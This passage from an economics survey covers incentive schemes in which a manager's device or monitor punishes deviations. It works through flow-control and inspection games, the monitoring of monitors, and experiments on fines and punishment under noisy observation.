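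The argument is weaker when players care about more than one thing. In the flow-control game of Canzian and co-authors, several users send packets through a server with capacity μ, and user i's payoff is

(own rate)^t_i × (spare capacity).

More spare capacity means shorter delays, and the user's type t_i measures how much the user values speed over short delays. An affine rule deters user i from exceeding a target rate only if the device adds at least

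c_i = t_i × (spare capacity at the target)/(target rate) − 1

for each unit of excess. If the capacity is 5 and two users each have a target of 1, this is 2 for a user with a type of 1 and 3.5 for a user with a type of 1.5. The manager doesn't need to know each user's type, however. A rate high enough for the highest possible type will deter the others too, provided the device can send enough traffic.

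### Asking players what they want

The manager may still need to know what players value to choose a good target. *Designing Information Revelation and Intervention with an Application to Flow Control* therefore adds reports to the model. The manager announces the scheme, each player reports a type, and the device recommends an action to each player. The players then act, and the device observes their actions exactly and responds.

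The benchmark is what the manager could achieve if all users were honest and obedient without incentives. The paper proves that a scheme can reach this benchmark exactly when two conditions hold. First, for every combination of types, the device must be able to sustain the ideal profile without intervening when users comply. Second, users must prefer to report their types honestly, given that everyone will follow the recommendations and the device will stay idle.

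The threat of intervention helps get users to follow recommendations, but not to report their types honestly. A user who overstates their type and then follows the recommendation looks exactly like an honest user of the higher type, so the device has no deviation to punish.

In the flow-control game, the manager wants to maximise the geometric mean of the users' payoffs. With n users, the ideal rate for user i is t_i·μ/(n + the sum of all types), where t_i is the user's type and μ is the capacity. For two users and a capacity of 5, the next table shows what a user with a type below 1 gets from reporting it honestly and from claiming to be of type 1.

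| User's true type | Other user's type | Payoff from honesty | Payoff from claiming 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.92 | 3.38 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.69 | 2.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.02 | 3.28 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.74 | 2.99 |

If the possible types are 0.1 and 1, lying would give the low type far more speed than it wants, and longer delays. If they are 0.8 and 1, lying gives the low type a small increase in speed that it does want. More generally, the paper proves that no scheme reaches the benchmark if the gaps between neighbouring types are small enough or if types vary continuously.

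More users also make lying more attractive, because each user's claim has less effect on the total delay. The paper concludes that the manager can reach the benchmark with up to three users when types 0.1 and 1 are equally likely. But its own condition fails at three, where a low type expects 2.99 from lying and 2.97 from honesty, so the correct limit seems to be two.

When the manager cannot achieve the benchmark, it can distort its recommendations to give users a reason to report honestly. The paper gives an algorithm that starts from the ideal rates and raises them step by step, towards the rates users would choose without a device, until no user gains by lying. Alternatively, the manager can ignore the reports and give everyone the same recommendation. In the computed examples, the algorithm does better with fewer than eight users and the uniform recommendation does better with eight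 or more, since the mix of types is easier to predict in a large group.

*Intervention with Private Information, Imperfect Monitoring and Costly Communication* (Zorzi, 2013) extends this framework to cases in which messages may be noisy and the designer may observe actions with error. The designer can still reach the benchmark, but only under some conditions. The paper again offers a simpler scheme for cases where the best one is too hard to construct.

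### Deviations by groups

Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable deviations by a single player. A strong equilibrium also rules out joint deviations from which every member of a group gains. The extreme rule that punishes only a lone deviator can fail this stricter test badly.

In the shared-resource game with ten players, each has a target of 0.6 and gets a payoff of 3.6 when all of them meet it. If two of them agree to use 1.8 each, the rule prescribes no intervention because more than one player has deviated. Quality falls from 6 to 3.6, and the two get 6.48 each while the other eight get 2.16 each.

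The blunt rule, which responds with full force to any departure, prevents this. Suppose m of the N players deviate together. The same calculation as for one deviator shows that they cannot raise their total payoff if the device's capability is at least

(q/2b) · (1 − √(m/N))².

With ten players, q = 12 and b = 1, this is 2.81 for a lone deviator, 1.83 for a pair and 0.51 for a group of five. Larger groups are easier to deter because they bear more of the loss in quality that their overuse causes. So a device that can deter every lone deviator under the blunt rule can also deter every group, even one whose members can pay one another.

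On the shared channel, a device that jams every slot after any deviation leaves everyone with nothing. As Park and van der Schaar note, this deters joint deviations as well as individual ones. But some devices can cancel only one player's payoff at a time, so if two players deviate together, at least one escapes punishment and may be able to compensate the other.

### An inspector who cannot commit

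All these rules work only if the players believe the manager will follow them. An inspection game shows the value of commitment. A player chooses whether to comply with a regulation, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. Each cell lists the player's payoff, then the inspector's.

| | Inspector does not inspect | Inspector inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Player complies | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Player violates | 1, −10 | −4, −6 |

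Suppose that both choose at the same time. If the player were certain to comply, the inspector would save the cost of inspecting, but then the player would violate. If the player were certain to violate, the inspector would always inspect, and the player would rather comply. So the only equilibrium is mixed. The player is indifferent when the inspector inspects with probability s such that

(1 − s) · 1 − 4s = 0, which gives s = 1/5.

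The inspector is indifferent when the player violates with probability v such that

−10v = −(1 − v) − 6v, which also gives v = 1/5.

The inspector's expected payoff is −2.

Now suppose the inspector can commit in advance to inspecting one time in five. The player is still indifferent, and the usual assumption is that an indifferent player does what the inspector prefers, so the player complies. The inspector inspects as often as before, but violations stop, which raises the inspector's payoff to −0.2. Inspecting 21% of the time would make compliance strictly better for the player and lower the inspector's payoff by only 0.01. Without commitment, some violations have to occur, because otherwise the inspector would have no reason to inspect.

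For the same reason, harsher penalties do not reduce violations when the inspector cannot commit. If a detected violation lowers the player's payoff by 9 instead of 4, the inspector needs to inspect only 10% of the time. But the player still violates 20% of the time, and the inspector's payoff is still −2. With commitment, the inspector's payoff would rise to −0.1.

### Reputation in place of commitment

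A manager who expects to use a device repeatedly may carry out threats to keep them credible. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma with the shut-off device and exact observation, a new pair of players arrives each period and knows whether the manager has punished every lone defector so far. If the manager ever fails to punish one, all later players expect no punishment and defect.

After a lone defection, shutting everything off reduces today's average payoff from 2.25 to 0, but it keeps the later average at 3 instead of 1. The manager will punish if

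3δ ≥ 2.25(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53.

A manager who is patient enough therefore needs no formal commitment, and never has to carry out the threat because nobody defects.

When observation is noisy, the manager does have to carry out punishments, and needs a reason to do so each time even though they hurt the manager too. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) studies this problem for a government that relies on a local authority to prevent disturbances such as riots. In each period, the government either leaves the task to the authority or intervenes with force. If it leaves the task to the authority, it sees how large the disturbance is but not how hard the authority tried to prevent it. If it intervenes, it can use more force than it needs to control the disturbances. The excess force hurts both sides and serves only as punishment.

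If the government could commit, any intervention would last forever at a constant intensity. The threat of permanent intervention gives the authority the strongest incentive, so the government can reserve intervention for very large disturbances. But carrying out the threat would leave the government worse off than controlling the region with minimal force, so the threat isn't credible without commitment.

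In the best equilibrium without commitment, interventions are temporary but recurring, so after the first one the two sides alternate between cooperation and punishment. The authority works hard until a disturbance exceeds a threshold, and the government then intervenes with excess force for a random length of time. The government is willing to accept the losses from intervening because the authority will cooperate again afterwards. If the government used less force than expected, the authority would stop making an effort, and the government would have to control the region itself from then on.

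This creates a trade-off between intensity and duration. The more force the government has to use, the sooner cooperation must resume to make up for the cost. Beyond some point, extra force makes the whole punishment milder for the authority, because the punishment becomes so much shorter. The best intensity i* satisfies

A/g′(i*) = (D + A·i*)/(g(i*) − η).

Here A is the government's cost per unit of excess force, and g(i) is the authority's loss in a period of intervention at intensity i. η is the authority's cost of effort, and D is the government's extra loss from disturbances when it intervenes instead of relying on that effort. The left side is the government's cost of inflicting one more unit of harm by intervening more intensely, and the right side is its cost of doing so by intervening for longer.

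For example, if A = 1, D = 3, η = 1 and g(i) = 2 + 2√i, the best intensity is about 1.70. Raising η to 1.5 increases the best intensity to 2.25. Padró i Miquel and Yared prove that when effort becomes more costly to the authority, interventions become more intense, shorter and more likely. When force becomes less costly, interventions also become more intense, but less likely.

They relate the model to the early Roman Empire, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the Chechen wars, where they find that interventions were temporary, repeated and, according to outside observers, often excessively destructive. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The model also assumes that both sides settle on an efficient equilibrium, which is a strong assumption for parties in a violent conflict.

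### Monitoring the monitor

An automatic device needs no incentive to observe, but many monitoring technologies depend on people, who may want to avoid the effort of observing or may lie about what they saw. Rahman proposes a contract that gives the monitor an incentive to monitor, even if only the monitor knows what they observed. The manager occasionally and secretly asks the worker to misbehave, and pays the monitor for detecting it.

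Suppose monitoring costs Robinson 1 a day, and the manager secretly tells Friday to rest on 10% of days. Robinson receives 11 for correctly reporting that Friday rested and pays 1.2 for reporting it wrongly. If Robinson monitors and reports honestly, he expects 0.1 × 11 − 1 = 0.1. If he doesn't monitor, he gets 0 by always reporting that Friday worked, and expects 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.02 by always reporting that Friday rested. So monitoring and reporting honestly is best for him. Friday also has a reason to work when told to, because the manager can fine him if Robinson reports that he rested.

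The reward must be larger when secret rest days are rarer. If Friday rests on only 1% of days, the reward must be above 100. The scheme also depends on secrecy. If Friday tells Robinson about his instructions, Robinson can claim the reward without monitoring, and the two can share it.

Adding monitors doesn't necessarily prevent collusion. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers guardians who monitor one another in a chain, where any two neighbours can make a corrupt deal to avoid punishments that are inefficient for them. It concludes that monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited.

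A corrupt official may also threaten the monitor. *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2012) studies a manager who commits to intervening with probability σ₁ after a report of corruption and σ₀ after a report of honesty. The official then commits to how severely to retaliate against the monitor if the manager intervenes.

If the manager set σ₁ = 1 and σ₀ = 0, an intervention would prove that the monitor had reported corruption, so the official could threaten enormous retaliation. The monitor would stay silent, the manager would never intervene, and the official would never have to carry out the threat. The manager must therefore sometimes intervene after a report of honesty as well, so that the official still suffers a loss when the monitor stays silent.

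For example, suppose that corruption is worth 1 to the official and an intervention costs a corrupt official 2. Retaliation costs the official as much as it hurts the monitor. When the manager intervenes against a corrupt official, the monitor gains 1 if they reported the corruption and 0 if they covered it up. Silencing the monitor then takes retaliation of

r = σ₁/(σ₁ − σ₀).

A corrupt official loses 2σ₁ by letting the monitor report and σ₀(2 + r) by silencing the monitor. The official will stay honest if both losses are at least as large as the gain from corruption. The policy with the least intervention after reports of honesty is σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₀ = 0.25, which makes both losses exactly 1. If the manager instead always intervened after a report of corruption, σ₀ would have to be at least 0.29, because a more revealing response makes the monitor easier to intimidate.

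The manager in this example therefore chooses to respond less to the reports than it could. This is consistent with the earlier result that a better signal never hurts a committed manager, because that result takes the signal's probabilities as given. Here they depend on the rule, which affects what the monitor is willing to report.

Intimidation also makes a lack of complaints hard to interpret, because officials may be honest or monitors may be afraid to report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that the manager can distinguish these cases from complaint data by varying the intervention rates. But the manager can reliably rule out unreported corruption only after trying rates at which officials are corrupt and monitors report it.

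## Do people in experiments respond to punishment and observation as the theory predicts?

The most direct tests of the intervention model are experiments in which a computer punishes by a rule fixed in advance. In many other experiments the subjects decide whom to punish, so the results also depend on how willing people are to punish and whether they pick the right targets.

Most of these studies use a public goods game. Each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot pays each member a fraction of a token, such as 0.3. In a group of five, contributing a token would then cost the contributor 0.7 on balance but pay the group 1.5 in total. A selfish player keeps everything, although everyone would do better if everyone contributed.

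### When a computer imposes the fines

Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, had 390 students play this game in groups of five, with 20 points each. After five rounds without fines, the computer fined some subjects 0.6 points and others 0.8 points for every point they kept. Without a fine, a player gains 0.7 points by keeping a point instead of contributing it, so the larger fine should make selfish players contribute everything and the smaller one should have no effect. When contributions were observed exactly, the larger fine raised the average contribution from 24% of the endowment to 86%, but the smaller fine also roughly doubled contributions.

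The experimenters then introduced errors, with a probability of 25% or 50%. In one condition, an error meant that the computer charged the maximum fine whatever the subject had done. In the other, it meant that the computer charged nothing. In both conditions, keeping a point raised the expected fine by only (1 − error rate) times the normal amount. For the larger fine this was 0.6 or 0.4, less than the 0.7 saved by keeping the point, so contributions should have fallen to zero. They fell by only 23% to 42%, depending on the treatment. Contributions also fell under the smaller fine, where selfish players would have contributed nothing even without errors.

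So people responded in the predicted direction, but gradually. Markussen and colleagues suggest that some people dislike free riding when others contribute, so a partial incentive is enough for them. (No control group repeated the error-free fines, so part of the fall could have come from repetition, though they think this unlikely.)

The theory more accurately predicts how false fines compare with missed fines. The two errors weaken the incentive equally, and they reduced contributions by about the same amount in three of the four treatments. In the fourth, which had the larger fine and a 50% error rate, contributions were 1.7 points lower under false fines than under missed fines.

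False fines are still worse for the players than missed fines, because even full contributors have to pay them. The expected difference is the error rate times the maximum fine. The experimenters asked subjects how many points they would give up to face missed fines instead of false ones, or how many they would demand to accept false fines instead. The procedure rewarded honest answers.

| Fine per point kept | Error rate | Predicted value (points) | Average answer (points) |
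|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | 3 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 4 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 8 | 5.5 |

Subjects' answers were close to the predictions at the lower error rate and below them at the higher one. Among subjects who scored well on a test of careful reasoning, answers didn't differ significantly from the predictions in any treatment. Subjects rated false fines as more unfair than missed ones, but they apparently weren't willing to pay extra for fairness.

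In seven of the eight combinations of fine, error rate and error type, subjects earned significantly less than they had in the first round without any fines. First-round earnings are a demanding benchmark, because voluntary contributions started at about 40% and then declined. More importantly, the fines were not the best ones for a noisy environment. To make contributing worthwhile again, the fine would have to rise to 0.93 per point at a 25% error rate and to 1.4 at 50%. If everyone then contributed, each would get 30 points before fines. False fines would reduce this to about 25 points at the 25% error rate and 16 at the 50% rate, compared with the 20 that selfish players get without fines. Missed fines would not reduce full contributors' earnings. The experiment therefore tests how people react when noise undermines a rule, but not whether a rule designed for the noise would work.

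In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) also found that people responded more gradually than their model predicted. Participants moved between two groups with different inspection probabilities and fines, depending on whether earlier inspections had found them complying. A simple model of bounded rationality, in which people don't always choose the best option, explained the difference.

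The theory also predicts that doubling the size of a penalty deters players as much as doubling its probability, if they care only about their average payoff. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2009) found that a more severe penalty deterred subjects more than an equivalent increase in its probability. But in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* (Baumann and Friehe), where subjects could take money and third parties could punish them, potential violators responded strongly to the probability of punishment they expected and not to its size. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (Sousa, 2010) found that punishment could not promote cooperation when enforcement was improbable. These results make it hard to say how people would respond to the rare and enormous penalties in Mirrlees's example.

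### When players decide whom to punish

A central punisher is not necessarily committed to a punishment rule. In *Enforcement and Compliance in an Uncertain World* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2009), one subject acted as a monitor who received unreliable reports and then decided whether to punish. Markussen and colleagues point out that the number of mistaken punishments in such a design depends on the monitor's choices as well as on the noise in the reports.

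In other experiments, any group member can pay to reduce another's earnings. Since these games have a known last round, selfish players would never punish or contribute, however good their information. Subjects do both, so these experiments mainly show how noisy information affects behaviour that would not occur if players were selfish.

*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) studied 192 subjects in groups of four over ten rounds. Each subject had 20 tokens to keep or put in a shared pot, and every token in the pot paid each member 0.4 tokens. Subjects then received a separate signal of every other member's contribution, which was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time and otherwise showed a random wrong number. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

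Subjects punished on 13% of occasions when signals were exact, 18% when they were 90% accurate and 25% when they were 50% accurate. The researchers had expected subjects to punish less when they were less sure. Each punishment became slightly milder as accuracy fell, but total spending on punishment still rose. The third parties in Baumann and Friehe's game did take the quality of the evidence into account, so the result may depend on whether the punishers have a stake in the outcome.

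| | Average contribution (of 20) | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment, exact signals | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| Punishment, signals 50% accurate | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| No punishment, signals 50% accurate | 8.8 | 35.3 |

Each subject would earn 30 if nobody contributed or punished, and 42 if everybody contributed and nobody punished. When signals were 50% accurate, the option to punish eliminated most of the gain over 30 that subjects made when they could not punish. When signals were 90% accurate, subjects contributed almost as much as with exact signals, but their earnings in the last five rounds were no higher than when they could not punish.

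The subjects are not to blame for all of this, because even a committed device would achieve little with the least accurate signals. Suppose that it received one signal of 50% accuracy about each player and could only impose fines. To make full contribution the best choice, it would have to fine a player about 1.26 tokens for each token by which the signal fell short of 20. Full contributors would then lose 6.6 tokens on average to mistaken fines and earn 35.4, almost exactly what the subjects earned without punishment. At 90% accuracy, the same calculation gives earnings of 41.3. So punishment could in theory be very useful at 90% accuracy, but the subjects did not get that benefit.

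Mistaken punishment also affected later behaviour. After receiving one punishment point, subjects who had contributed less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens, while those who had contributed at least the average cut theirs by about 0.5. Grechenig and colleagues found no significant difference in these reactions between exact and noisy signals, so innocent subjects apparently did not excuse a punishment that might have been an honest mistake.

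### Stronger punishment under noise

Short experiments may exaggerate the cost of punishment, because groups need time to establish cooperation. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) therefore had 339 subjects play 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, a member either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which gave all three members 10 tokens each. In the noisy treatments, the public record always showed "no contribution" for members who kept their tokens, and had a 10% chance of showing it for a member who contributed. Regular punishment took three tokens from the target for each token the punisher spent, up to the target's earnings in that round, and strong punishment took six with no limit.

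| Punishment | Contribution, exact | Contribution, noisy | Earnings, exact | Earnings, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

Contributions were lower with noise in every row, but the difference is statistically significant only for strong punishment. With noise and regular punishment, members earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had ever contributed or punished. Ambrus and Greiner conclude that, under noise, regular punishment is worse than none and strong punishment does about as well as none. The conclusion about regular punishment is less secure, because their regression supports it but a simpler comparison of group averages finds no significant difference between regular punishment and none (p = 0.32).

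A committed device would do much better in this game. Free riding saves 10 tokens, and contributing lowers the chance of a bad record from 100% to 10%, so a fine of 11.1 tokens after each bad record is enough to deter free riding. If everyone contributed, mistaken fines would cost each member 1.1 tokens per round on average, leaving each with 28.9 tokens.

Subjects punished too mildly and sometimes punished the wrong people. A bad record cost its holder at most 6.7 tokens on average under regular punishment, less than the 10 saved by free riding, and about 10 under strong punishment. Members with a good record, which in this design proved that they had contributed, still received 0.4 punishment points on average under regular punishment. They received 0.7 in the first round, when nobody could have been taking revenge for earlier behaviour. Contributors also received some punishment when observation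 was exact, so noise is not the only reason that innocent players are punished.

Changing who decides on punishment can reduce this problem. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015), groups punished by majority vote. This raised cooperation and earnings under both exact and noisy observation, mainly because majorities were less likely to punish contributors. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer et al., 2016) found that giving one member all the power to punish stopped the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation.

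### When players can only punish by defecting

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) reports an experiment in which 206 subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, each pair's game continued with probability 0.9, which works like a discount factor of 0.9. In one treatment, subjects saw their partner's actions exactly. In the other two, they saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals in the public treatment, while each saw only the signal about the other in the private treatment. Average payoffs were the same in all three treatments.

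| | Exact | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperation after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Estimated share who always cooperate | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Estimated share who always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |

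Noise did not reduce cooperation. Cooperation over all rounds was significantly higher with noisy public signals than with exact observation, although Aoyagi and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on this comparison as inconclusive.

Subjects achieved this by being more lenient. If both players defected forever after the first bad signal about either of them, false alarms would leave them with only 37% of the possible gain from cooperation. Under noise, the most common cooperative strategies were instead to defect only after several bad signals, or to weigh good signals against bad ones. In theory, this leniency helps because it reduces the damage from false alarms. But under public signals, a fifth of subjects seem to have cooperated unconditionally. Cooperation can't be an equilibrium if everyone does this, because each player could then defect without consequences. Innocent players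 also suffered, because about half of the subjects who had cooperated and then saw a bad signal defected in the next round, whether or not their partner had really defected.

The results of the private treatment are the hardest to reconcile with theory. Under the strict requirement of Cavounidis and colleagues that an equilibrium work for all sufficiently patient players, subjects should always defect when private signals are independent, as they were here. Yet they cooperated as often as with exact observation. Subjects also did not seem to be playing the simplest equilibrium that allows cooperation, in which players randomise according to the last signal alone. In that equilibrium, the gap between cooperation rates after good and bad signals should be 29 percentage points under exact observation and 37 in the noisy treatments. The measured gap was instead largest under exact observation,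 at 35 points, compared with 25 for public signals and 30 for private ones.
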